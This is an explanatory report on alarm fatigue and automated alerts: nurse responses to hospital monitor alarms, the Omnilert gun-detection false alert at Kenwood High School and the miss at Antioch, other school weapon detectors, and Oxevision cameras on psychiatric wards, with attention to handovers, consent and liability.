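*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) tested whether needless alarms slow nurses' responses. The researchers placed up to six small cameras in patients' rooms at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, with written consent from the nurse and a parent, and filmed 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. By this standard, 87% of alarms about a patient's condition were non-actionable in intensive care, and 99% were on an ordinary ward.

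The researchers timed how long a nurse outside the room took to come in or look through a window or door. Most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor". The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half and to three-quarters of the potentially critical alarms.

| Non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care, half | Intensive care, three-quarters | Ward, half | Ward, three-quarters |
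|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, responses slowed steadily as needless alarms increased. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower.

Alert fatigue would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that fatigue was the cause. There were too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness, and the busiest group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since a nurse who is busy elsewhere will respond slowly and leave a loose sensor unfixed, which causes more needless alarms. Or the nurse may have checked ten minutes earlier, seen a healthy baby kicking at the wires, and reasonably decided to finish another task. To separate these explanations,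 researchers would have to vary the number of needless alarms while keeping everything else the same.

A larger study by Bonafide's group, published in 2017, compared more of the possible influences on response time in 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. Livernois reports in *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* that nurses with a single patient responded in 3.5 minutes and those with more patients in 10.6. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would compound to about three times as long after eight hours. Nurses in their first year took 4.4 minutes, while more experienced nurses took 8.8. The researchers suggested that years of needless alarms may affect response times more than those of the past two hours, although new nurses may also respond quickly because they cannot yet tell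 which alarms are harmless.

Nurses responded to alarms in about 6 minutes when no relatives were with the child, compared with about 12 minutes when relatives were present. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* offers a likely reason. Nurses in that study who did not respond to an alarm mentioned that it had been brief, that they had just assessed the patient, or that a relative in the room would call them if anything was wrong. Nurses who gave the last reason were in effect relying on relatives to help monitor the child, perhaps without the relatives knowing it.

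Slow responses may therefore reflect judgement as well as fatigue. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary of the study, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, reports an average response time of under one minute for actionable alarms and infers that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms mattered. But the study included only 50 actionable alarms, so it could easily have missed rare but potentially fatal misjudgements.

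Later work also suggests that the effect of alarm numbers varies by setting. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alarms an hour lengthened that time by one second. Confirming an alarm is a weaker response than going to the patient, so these times are not comparable with those in Philadelphia. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed measure of alarm fatigue. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (2026) surveyed nurses in neonatal and paediatric intensive care. Those with more alarm fatigue reported more reasons for missed care, but the association was weak.

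### Deaths after unanswered alarms

In January 2010, a heart patient died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. *Heart alarm was off* (Kowalczyk, 2010) reported that someone had inadvertently left an alarm on the patient's monitor switched off. Other warnings still worked, but ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the beeps at the central station or seeing the messages on three hallway signs as the patient's heart slowed and then stopped over 20 minutes (*Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital*, The Boston Globe, 2010).

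Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death because the nurses did not remember the alarms. The nurses could also have failed to hear them because the ward was too noisy. The hospital evidently considered this possible, because it temporarily assigned one nurse in each unit to listen for alarms. Within a day, it also disabled the off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors. The Boston Globe's *MA 'alarm fatigue' suit settled* (2011) reports that the hospital later paid the family $850,000.

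Disabling the off switch would not have helped at MetroWest Medical Center, also in Massachusetts. A newspaper article republished by the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2011) describes a patient whose monitor cables had slipped off his chest nearly three hours before a nurse found him without a pulse. The monitor sounded an alarm about the cables, but someone silenced it without reattaching them. With the cables off, the monitor had no heartbeat to analyse, so the crisis alarm never sounded.

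The fullest account of who was responsible comes from a veterans' hospital in Aurora, Colorado, where technicians remotely monitored at least 86 beds and called nurses when something was wrong. In spring 2023, a patient with lung cancer set off four oxygen alarms of the most urgent kind within six minutes. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Failures by Telemetry Medical Instrument Technicians and Leaders' Response* (2024) found that the technician made no outgoing call until about 19 minutes after the fourth alarm. A minute later, staff found the patient without a pulse. The technician, who had kept no log, claimed to have told a nursing assistant, but the assistant could not recall it.

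Twelve days later, a colleague reported that this technician habitually disabled oxygen alarms, changed their limits and set the phone to "do not disturb". An internal inquiry partly substantiated the allegation, and the hospital moved the technician away from patient care. That summer it also moved a second technician, who had allegedly silenced another patient's alarm. Nurses learned of that patient's dangerous heart rhythm only hours later, but the patient recovered enough to go home.

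The Inspector General also found that managers had known since September 2022 that technicians were not monitoring alarms as required, and had responded with training and a letter of expectations. Two managers said they had checked compliance afterwards, but neither could produce any records. Nobody filed a safety report about the death. The hospital's risk manager said safety staff would probably have rejected one anyway, because the event looked like individual misconduct. Rejecting a report for that reason is a serious flaw in a safety system, since blaming one person would have ended the search for other causes. National guidance said staff should not reject a report where there was a wider risk. The Inspector General addressed all six recommendations to the hospital's director.

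The inquiry could not determine whether the missing records had affected the patient's care. The patient was very ill and had a do-not-resuscitate order, so a prompt call might not have prevented the death.

### Fewer alarms, and what happened to patients

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert about alarm safety in 2013. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* explains that the Commission's National Patient Safety Goals for 2014 then required hospitals to make their alarm systems safer. Hospital leaders have to treat alarms as a priority and set policies for managing them. The goal was still in the Commission's standards in July 2023, a few months after the death in Aurora, where the Inspector General found little oversight of alarms.

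Hospitals can reduce alarms. Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore cut them on one unit from 300 to 100 per patient per day, according to the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *'Alarm fatigue' a factor in 2nd death*. A nurse with three patients would still face 300 a day. A San Francisco hospital replaced its alarms for one harmless heart rhythm with text messages, which Drew and colleagues expected to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. That is only about 1% of the total, so a hospital needs many such changes to make a ward noticeably quieter.

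A short delay before an alarm sounds can remove far more alarms, because many problems correct themselves. In the unit that *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes, 94% of oxygen alarms were of the less urgent kind, and two-thirds of those ended without anyone silencing them. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis of stored data in which lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds would have cut alarms by 70%. The analysis had no data on how the longer delay would have affected patients. Drew's group was completing a randomised trial that combined a 20-second delay with a lower oxygen limit, 88% instead of 90%.

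How long a monitor should wait before sounding an alarm depends on how dangerous the condition is. If the San Francisco monitors had waited 10 seconds before reporting ventricular tachycardia, they would have raised 85% fewer true alarms for it and still sounded an alarm for all 12 life-threatening episodes. A 30-second delay would have removed more alarms, but Drew and colleagues considered that too long for staff to lose in each of those emergencies.

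A recent study tracked safety over a longer period in a children's heart unit, which reduced alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day over three and a half years (summarised by Philips, 2026, which makes patient monitors). The unit customised its alarm rules, introduced new technology, reorganised staff work and silenced alarms in patients' rooms while still notifying staff. Safety events did not increase. This is encouraging, but the study compared results over time without random assignment, and the unit made several changes at once, so nobody can tell which changes mattered. Serious events are also rare enough that a small increase would be hard to detect in one unit.

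These programmes give good evidence that hospitals can remove most alarms and some evidence that doing so causes no obvious harm. None showed that patients did better, although a benefit is plausible because nurses would have more time and more reason to believe an alarm.

### Software that predicts deterioration

Hospitals now also use AI to predict which patients are about to deteriorate or develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. These systems add to the alerts nurses already receive. In *Deciding with the machine*, an editorial in a nursing journal, Limongi (2026) imagines a nurse who reflexively dismisses the third sepsis alert of the night, and a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing. The novice's mistake resembles that of the X-ray readers who took an unmarked film as evidence of health. Limongi adds that most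 studies evaluate only the algorithm's accuracy, not how nurses respond to it.

AI could instead filter the existing alarms. If a filter had removed 90% of the false alarms that Drew and colleagues identified and 1% of the true ones, the share of true alarms would have risen from 11% to 55%. The filter would also have suppressed about 14 true alarms in a month. Most true alarms needed no treatment, so all 14 might have been safe to suppress, but they might also have included one of the 12 life-threatening episodes. A hospital therefore needs to know which true alarms a filter removes as well as how many.

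## Gun-detecting cameras in American schools: a false alert and a missed gun

School staff who receive a gun alert often have only an image to judge by, whereas a nurse who doubts an alarm can go and look at the patient. The people the staff call may also arrive with guns drawn. Omnilert's Gun Detect software made opposite errors at two American schools. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, it flagged a pupil holding a bag of Doritos, and police handcuffed four teenagers although reviewers had already cancelled the alert. At Antioch High School in Nashville, it raised no alert before a pupil shot and killed one schoolmate and wounded two others.

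### Who sees a detection

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that works with a school's existing cameras. It searches the frames for people and the objects around them but does not try to identify anyone. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), detections above a set threshold go first to Omnilert's own monitoring staff, who decide whether to forward them to the school district. Baltimore County allocates $560,000 a year for this monitoring. The Baltimore Banner puts the district's contract with Omnilert at $2.6 million over three years, ending in 2027. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education counts 9,500 cameras in the system, more than the district's own count.

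The district's central safety staff then validate or cancel the alert. The school's principal, its safety assistants, and designated people in the police department receive the alert at the same time as the central staff.

Charles County, also in Maryland, installed the same software in 2023 but sends alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told Griffin (2025) that principals are not security experts and that limiting the number of people who see alerts can prevent miscommunication. When Stoddard needs to know who is in a picture, he sends it to the principal, so the principal still contributes local knowledge, but only after a security specialist has looked at the alert. Baltimore County's spokesperson would not compare the two arrangements, but noted that the county has far more pupils than Charles County.

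### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four Black teenagers were eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while they waited for a ride home from football practice. The software flagged one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen. The table combines the timeline that Baltimore County Public Schools published with what investigators and the company later said each person knew.

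| Time | Who acted | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff | The camera image | Judged that it showed a gun and forwarded it |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police department liaison | The forwarded alert | Cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal | The alert and its video, but not the cancellation | Reported the alert to the school's police officer |
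| After 7:17 | The school's police officer | The principal's report | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first patrol officer | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Arrived at the school |

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) cites the students' later legal complaint, which says that at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their backpacks, but found no weapon. Police body-camera footage shows the drawn guns and the handcuffing. One officer thanked the boys for not running away, because that "would have been a real problem".

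If Allen had been carrying a gun, nineteen minutes would have been a very slow response from a system that schools buy for its speed. The intended procedure was much faster, since the reviewers could have called the police by 7:06. The delay should also have made people suspicious, because the alert was thirteen minutes old when the principal reported it, and somebody had probably dealt with it already.

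### A misjudged image and a lost cancellation

Omnilert's own reviewer was the first person who might have shown automation bias in this case. A company spokesperson told Griffin that staff had "verified" the image because it closely resembled someone holding a gun, and that most people would still see a gun in it. Police showed the picture to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several officers thought so too when they looked at the picture together after the search.

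Those officers already knew what Allen had been holding. The district's reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes without knowing this, which is much better evidence that a careful viewer could recognise the mistake. Omnilert has declined to share the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the mistake was.

Even if the error was obvious, Omnilert's reviewer may have been cautious rather than over-trusting. The company says it wants trained people to review anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. Under that policy, a reviewer should forward a doubtful image. But calling that image "verified" is misleading, since the next person may think the reviewer confirmed a gun when the reviewer meant only that somebody else should look.

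The principal is the second possible case. The Banner reported in November 2025 that the inspector general's office had found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The principal checked the evidence, so this was not complacency. The published findings do not show whether the principal gave the alert too much weight while checking, or found the picture unclear and decided that a needless call to the police was safer than a missed gun.

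They do identify a problem with the display. On a phone, zooming in on the pupil's hand could make a user miss the text message cancelling the alert. Participants in Skitka's flight experiment could see accurate gauges alongside the aid's wrong instructions, but the principal could lose sight of the correction by examining the picture more closely. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that officers had cleared the grounds.

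Training might have helped, but investigators could not determine who had received it. They heard that administrators had attended in-person sessions before the system was in use, but the district provided no attendance logs. The office also found that the district had held only a few meetings on the alert system and given no individual training.

A principal also gets little practice with alerts. The district's staff have received thousands since 2023. If they received 5,000 over two years, spread evenly across 165 schools, each principal would see about 15 a year, while the central office would see about seven a day. The central staff would soon learn what a typical false alert looks like. A principal might react more like the first-year nurses in Philadelphia, who responded faster than their experienced colleagues.

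The failed handover is easier to establish than automation bias. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation. If that is right, ten people in the police department had notice that there was no threat while their colleagues were driving to the school. A police department liaison had also helped to cancel the alert. Yet according to the complaint, the officers who responded had not seen the cancellation.

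WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports that the school district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. The principal's call had started a separate police response, which the cancellation in Omnilert's system did not stop. A correct message to the school's police officer, the precinct or the patrol officers would probably have prevented the stop, even if someone had misjudged the image. The handover was therefore the main failure at Kenwood. Automation bias may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did.

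The district first said that the principal had followed protocol by telling the school's police officer. It later said that administrators should work directly with the central security staff. A spokesperson was unsure of the rule two days after the incident, which suggests that it was not clear to everyone who had to follow it.

### How "may" became "with a weapon"

The alert also became more certain as it passed from person to person. Omnilert's spokesperson said the image showed "what appeared to be a firearm", and according to the district's timeline, the company issued the alert "for review". The principal later told parents about an alert that someone on campus *may* have a weapon, but the patrol officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person *with* a weapon.

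Neither the doubt nor the cancellation made it from the school to the patrol car. The district's wording of the final report also mentions neither the software nor the time of the alert, although at least one officer recognised the cause during the stop and said, "It's the Omnilert." A dispatcher who knew that the report came from a thirteen-minute-old software alert would have had an obvious reason to question the central safety office.

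According to the complaint, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, which may have created false certainty at the start. A principal could take this to mean that nine in ten such alerts are real. But guns are so rare in the scenes a school camera records that nearly all high-scoring alerts can still be false, as the base-rate calculation in the first section shows. In the district's own experience, far fewer than nine in ten alerts were real.

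### What "fewer than 1%" measures

The inspector general's office reported that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software initially flagged in Baltimore County. It also reported that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. The students' lawsuit cites the office's investigation for its claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives.

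An alert can be correct without requiring the police. Matthews notes that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that warranted a closer look. If a pupil brings a realistic toy gun to school, the software has identified the shape correctly, and staff should speak to the pupil, but they may have no reason to call the police.

People who use the same software disagree about what counts as a false positive. Stoddard told Griffin that Charles County had not had any, but he also described contacting parents whose children had been playing with toy weapons, so he evidently does not count a toy gun as a false positive. The same district could have a very low false positive rate by his definition and a rate of 99% by the lawsuit's.

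The figure can also overstate how many alerts involve a real gun, since police may respond and find none. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert brought officers to Parkville High School, in the same county, on a Friday evening. Students had to move while officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

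Someone deciding how to respond to an alert needs to know how likely it is to mean danger, and the lawsuit's figure is a better guide to that than the 90% score. If the two official figures cover the same detections, fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's initial detections needed the police. That rate could be acceptable where trained staff discard nearly every detection, but it becomes dangerous when someone outside that process treats a single alert as a sighting of a gun.

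To judge the software, the public would need to know how many alerts were for real guns, how many for toy guns, and how many for objects such as umbrellas or snack bags. A count of alerts that "required police notification" depends on both the software's accuracy and the district's policy on when to call.

### The students' lawsuit and the replies

On 17 November 2026, Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education, and individual school and police officials in the county's circuit court. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the plaintiffs, alleges in *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) that everyone from Omnilert's staff to the police missed or ignored clear evidence that there was no gun, and that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts.

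Much of the students' account matches what the district and the inspector general have said, including the prompt cancellation, the principal's later report and the armed response. Other parts remain allegations, such as the 90% score and the claims that Omnilert was negligent and that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. No court has decided whether the stop was lawful.

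The students' complaint goes further than the official findings. It accuses school officials of having "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" against false alerts, as quoted by Griffith (2026) in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*. The district did have a protocol, and its safety staff followed it within two minutes, but it had no reliable way to ensure that cancelling an alert stopped everyone else from acting on it. The inspector general did find weaknesses in the procedures, so the students may not need to claim that the district had no protocols at all.

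The students want compensatory and punitive damages, and a court order stopping the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argues in *Omnilert*, its page about the case, that an AI alert alone should not justify a stop or search, and that police need a reason to suspect each person they detain. The second point matters at Kenwood because the software flagged an object in one pupil's hand, and the police handcuffed and searched four pupils.

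After the students and their families sued, Omnilert apologised to them and said that what happened should not have happened. In WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026), the company also defended its process by arguing that the school's staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes and that this is why human review matters. The argument is fair about the district's reviewers, but it leaves out the company's own reviewer, who had forwarded the image as verified. It also leaves out the notifications, even though investigators recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of relying on its text messages.

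The district declined to comment on the lawsuit. Soon after the incident, Superintendent Myriam Rogers had said the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to check. That was true until 7:06 p.m., but what happened afterwards caused the harm. The district later accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which included reviewing how many people receive alerts and training school executives and police twice a year. It said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025.

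The police said their officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". This may be a reasonable defence of the patrol officers, who had a report of a weapon and apparently had not heard that the alert was cancelled, but it is a weaker defence of the department, which had a liaison among the people who cancelled it.

### The dispute over racial bias

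The inspector general's office had received complaints that the software targeted pupils of colour, and concluded that it "did not show any bias". According to the Banner, the software does not use race or gender and analyses only a moving object. The office said that at Kenwood it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that extended slightly beyond his fingers near his hip or pocket. The object's reflectiveness also contributed. Omnilert checks hand position to reduce false detections, but in this case the position of Allen's hand contributed to one.

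This explanation answers the charge that the software selects people by race, but it does not rule out a higher error rate for some groups. A detector that never receives a person's race could still make more mistakes with dark skin in poor light, for example, if its training images contained too few such scenes. Comparing false alerts across groups of pupils in similar conditions would test for this. The published accounts of the investigation describe no such comparison and contain no evidence that Omnilert has this fault.

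Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part. He doubts that the technology works fairly on Black people, especially those with dark skin. He has also asked whether the principal would have called the police if the boys had been white, which testing the software could not show.

The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy organisation in Maryland, also focuses on the adults. It argues that bias leads school staff to overreact to Black children, and points out that Black pupils make up 39% of the district's enrolment but receive 62% of its suspensions. Police in the county's schools arrest Black pupils at 2.7 times the rate of white pupils. These figures are good reason to ask whether bias played a part in this case, but neither they nor the inspector general's conclusion about the software can show why the principal made the call.

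### Antioch: the camera that did not see the gun

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School, killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then killed himself. Antonyous Henin, one of the two wounded students, had noticed the shooter and thought he needed support. The school had Omnilert's gun-detection software on some of its cameras, but no alert came before the shooting.

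The school district, Metro Nashville Public Schools, said that the software missed the gun because the shooter was too far from the cameras. In a statement that WPLN News published in full, Omnilert said that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. It said that only one of these was in the cafeteria, and that it was pointing at a different part of the room. The company also said that, as far as it knew, the shooter had kept the gun hidden until the shooting.

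The limitation differs between the two explanations. If the gun was in the picture but too small to recognise, the software missed it, which raises the question of what Omnilert had told the district about range. If the gun was never in the picture, the software had nothing to detect, and the question is who chose the camera and where it pointed. People relying on the system would have noticed no difference, because they would have received no alert in either case.

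As evidence that its system worked, Omnilert cites the system's detection, after the shooting, of weapons drawn by police officers on several cameras, including the one in the cafeteria. These alerts show that the software was running and could recognise a gun in the cafeteria camera's view, but not that it would have recognised the shooter's handgun from further away or in time. If the shooter drew the gun only when the shooting began, even a well-placed camera would have given a few seconds' warning at best.

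### Vendor, installer and buyer

In May 2026, Henin sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the Tennessee company that installed the system. The complaint accuses Omnilert of defective design, failing to warn customers about known limitations, negligent misrepresentation and breaking Tennessee's consumer protection law. It accuses System Integrations of negligence in installing, configuring, testing and maintaining the system. Omnilert had not answered in court when WPLN News reported on the case, and the allegations remain unproven.

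Omnilert's public defence is that the district decided where to use the software. The district is not a defendant in Henin's lawsuit, so the company is blaming the gap on a party that the case does not hold to account. Even if the company is right, it may still be liable. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) explains that a vendor whose product works as designed can be liable if it failed to disclose important limitations, such as the effects of distance, lighting and camera placement. A district needs to know what one cafeteria camera will miss before it can really choose between accepting the gap and paying for more coverage.

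The claim against the installer concerns how the system was set up in the building. Somebody had to decide which cameras to connect, check their views and test whether the software detected a gun at realistic distances. The published accounts do not establish how the district, the installer and Omnilert divided those tasks. A contract or a test report might settle this more convincingly than anything they have said since the shooting.

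Henin's lawyers also rely on Omnilert's advertising. According to WTVF, they say that the company promised to detect firearms "before a shot is fired", and that it later removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" and "saves lives" from its website and added warnings about false alerts. The lawyers see these changes as an admission, but a jury may not hear about them, because courts generally do not allow later improvements as proof of liability. If they did, companies would have a reason not to make improvements.

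The promise to detect a gun before a shot is fired holds only if a camera captures the gun in time. In its statement after the shooting, Omnilert described its product more narrowly, and more usefully for a buyer, as one that detects *visible* weapons on the cameras a customer connects and works best alongside other technology and trained staff.

### Did staff relax because of the system?

A school that trusts its gun detector might patrol less, search fewer bags or leave a camera unwatched. The omission errors seen in laboratory studies make this plausible, but no published account of Antioch shows that anyone became less watchful because the school had Omnilert. Henin's lawsuit alleges that the marketing gave administrators and the public a false sense of security, but that allegation is not evidence of what staff did.

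Such evidence would have to compare behaviour before and after a school installed the cameras, using sources such as patrol records or decisions to drop another safeguard. Antioch had no traditional metal detectors at the time of the shooting, but nobody has shown that the district decided against them because it had gun-detecting cameras. Even attentive staff might have missed the gun if the shooter kept it hidden until the last moment.

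The Kenwood case is not evidence that staff rely too much on the absence of alerts. The people there took an alert too seriously, and the case does not show how they behaved when there was none. Such over-reliance may still be common in schools, but it would be hard to notice because almost every day passes without a shooting, whether staff are watchful or complacent.

### Vendor claims and pupils' consent

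Days after the Antioch shooting, the Nashville district installed walk-through weapons detectors from another company, Evolv, at the school. It later added a second detection system in all its middle and high schools and put Omnilert on more cameras. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission had already accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. The complaint cited a school stabbing in which a student used a seven-inch knife that a scanner had failed to detect.

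Under the proposed settlement, Evolv could no longer make such claims without support, and certain school customers could cancel their contracts. The Commission's case was that the company had promised more than it could support, so it did not have to prove that the scanners were useless. A school that believes a scanner catches every weapon may see no reason to keep other safeguards, and a school that expects few false alarms may hire too few people to handle them.

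Cancelling a contract helps the buyer, but pupils have no contract and seldom have a choice about being monitored. Baltimore County says it told the public how Omnilert works and warned pupils not to bring lookalike weapons to school. This is notice rather than consent, and nothing in the warning would lead a pupil to expect trouble from a snack. Allen is now in therapy and avoids the benches where he was sitting when the police came. He has said he waits inside after practice until his ride arrives.

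Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania went further and let CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, use its pupils to help train a weapon detector called Wi-AI. Several other schools in the state also agreed to help train it. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and the software looks for patterns that suggest a concealed weapon. It can alert staff by text, email or dashboard. The system uses no cameras, and CurvePoint says it can track movement without storing information that identifies individuals.

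The detector often mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which might have made Wi-AI its main security system. The superintendent said the result was nowhere near that, and the school disabled the detector in November 2026. CurvePoint blamed environmental conditions and said that Hempfield was a testing site, not an operational deployment. The district is open to further tests and still uses its older walk-through detector.

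Even 95% accuracy would have been a poor target. Almost no pupil carries a gun into school, so a detector that never raised an alert would be right far more than 95% of the time. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of pupils would stop 50 of every 1,000 who arrived each morning. The school needed separate targets for missed weapons and false alerts.

Calling Hempfield a testing site may excuse the detector's errors, but it makes consent more important. A school can argue that a working detector protects the pupils it monitors. While the product is still in development, pupils supply data that benefits the company and may be searched because of its mistakes. Bonafide's group obtained written consent before filming anyone in the Philadelphia hospital. At Hempfield, after pupils came through the doors, the sensors kept gathering data about them to train the software. TechSpot reports that the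 school agreed to take part and that the district will get its money back. It does not mention consent from pupils or parents, or say what will happen to the data.

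## Cameras in psychiatric patients' bedrooms

A psychiatric patient may be on camera in the room where they sleep and undress, on a ward they have no legal right to leave. One such camera system is Oxevision, now also called LIO. The charity Patient Safety Learning says that half of England's mental health trusts, the NHS bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, have used it.

The Lampard Inquiry (2026) is a statutory inquiry into the deaths of more than 2,000 people under mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. It has taken evidence on what staff do with the camera system. Its chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, has not yet published her conclusions, so the witnesses' accounts are evidence rather than findings.

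### What the camera measures and when staff can look

Oxevision uses a camera and infrared sensors in the bedroom. Its software works out a patient's pulse and breathing rates from the images and detects events such as someone getting out of bed.

The inquiry asked two statisticians at the University of Oxford, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, to review the research. They found that the cameras' readings can match those that staff take on a ward, but only if the patient keeps still and the camera can see enough skin. Tattoos can interfere. The tests covered a limited range of skin tones, and the studies of psychiatric patients did not report skin tone, so they cannot show whether the readings are equally accurate for all skin tones.

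A leaflet for patients from CNTW, a trust in the north of England, explains when staff can look into the room.

| Reason for looking | What staff see |
|---|---|
| Checking pulse and breathing | A clear image for up to 15 seconds |
| An alert that the patient has spent a long time in the bathroom, is out of bed or has someone else in the room | A blurred image of the bedroom for up to 15 seconds |
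| A safety incident | Short recorded clips, on request |

The camera does not cover the bathroom, and the system has no microphone. Oxehealth, the system's maker, since renamed LIO, says that the system registers only when a person enters the bathroom and when they come back. A bathroom alert therefore means that a timer has run out. The accompanying image shows an empty bedroom, so staff have to go there to find out whether the patient is safe. Until the timer runs out, staff can learn nothing from the absence of an alert about what is happening in the bathroom.

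Psychiatric staff already check on patients day and night. Dewa, Broyd and colleagues report in *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients* (2023) that staff in high-secure hospitals mostly do this by looking through a window in the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes, and can miss an incident or a decline in health between checks. The checks also disturb sleep, and researchers have linked them to agitation, aggression and suicidal behaviour. The charity Rethink Mental Illness acknowledged in *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023) that some people might prefer to have their vital signs checked without being woken.

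Supporters offer two conflicting reasons for the camera. Staff should keep making every check if the camera is meant to catch what happens between checks, but they have to replace some visits with a look at a screen if it is meant to let patients sleep. Witnesses have repeatedly told the inquiry that Oxevision should not replace one-to-one observation, in which a member of staff stays with a patient, but this does not settle how far it may replace the brief, regular checks that most patients receive.

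Trusts differ in how they use Oxehealth's system, because the company leaves each trust to write its own protocol. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, a trust in the north-east of England, told the inquiry that it uses the system only to measure vital signs and send alerts at night. But its monthly reports for 2024 showed that staff also used it during the day. The trust's witness said that this would no longer happen.

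### From the bedroom door to the screen

Beverly Switzer, a healthcare assistant who worked on wards in Essex, told the inquiry that she had used Oxevision to carry out level 2 observations, which are checks at set intervals, on patients including Adam Steel. Her only training was a demonstration by another healthcare assistant, and she could not recall receiving the trust's written procedure.

Her evidence is the clearest example in the Lampard Inquiry's July hearings of a check on a screen replacing a visit. The closing summary by the inquiry's lawyer does not give the times of any alerts or checks in Steel's case, so it cannot show whether looking at a screen changed what happened to him.

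Staff who check on a patient by screen cannot speak to the patient, hear them or see into the bathroom, and a pulse reading does not show whether someone is in despair. Waiting for an alert instead of looking is riskier still, because it leaves staff open to omission errors.

Dewa and colleagues' study at Broadmoor, a high-secure hospital, mentions a patient whose deterioration the system failed to detect before they died. In *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"* (Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues, 2026), the researchers accept that the technology needs to detect deterioration better. They do not suggest that staff at Broadmoor had relied on it in place of their own checks, so the case is evidence of a software failure but not of an omission error by staff.

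Staff did not always go to the room when an alert sounded. Dawn Low, another witness from the Essex wards, said that "the noise was constant" and that she thought colleagues were "just carrying on and ignoring it". This resembles the alert fatigue of general hospital wards, but Low herself worked several shifts before she learned what the noise was, which is a lack of knowledge rather than fatigue. Fewer needless alerts would help a tired nurse, but someone in Low's position needed to know what the alert was and whose job it was to respond.

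Zoe Bunting, also from Essex, said that staff had no training before they began a pilot of the system, and that she learned to use it by talking to colleagues. This matters for judging individual staff, because a healthcare assistant who learns the job from someone who checks on screen may reasonably believe that this is how to do a check. The assistant could make this mistake without trusting the software very much.

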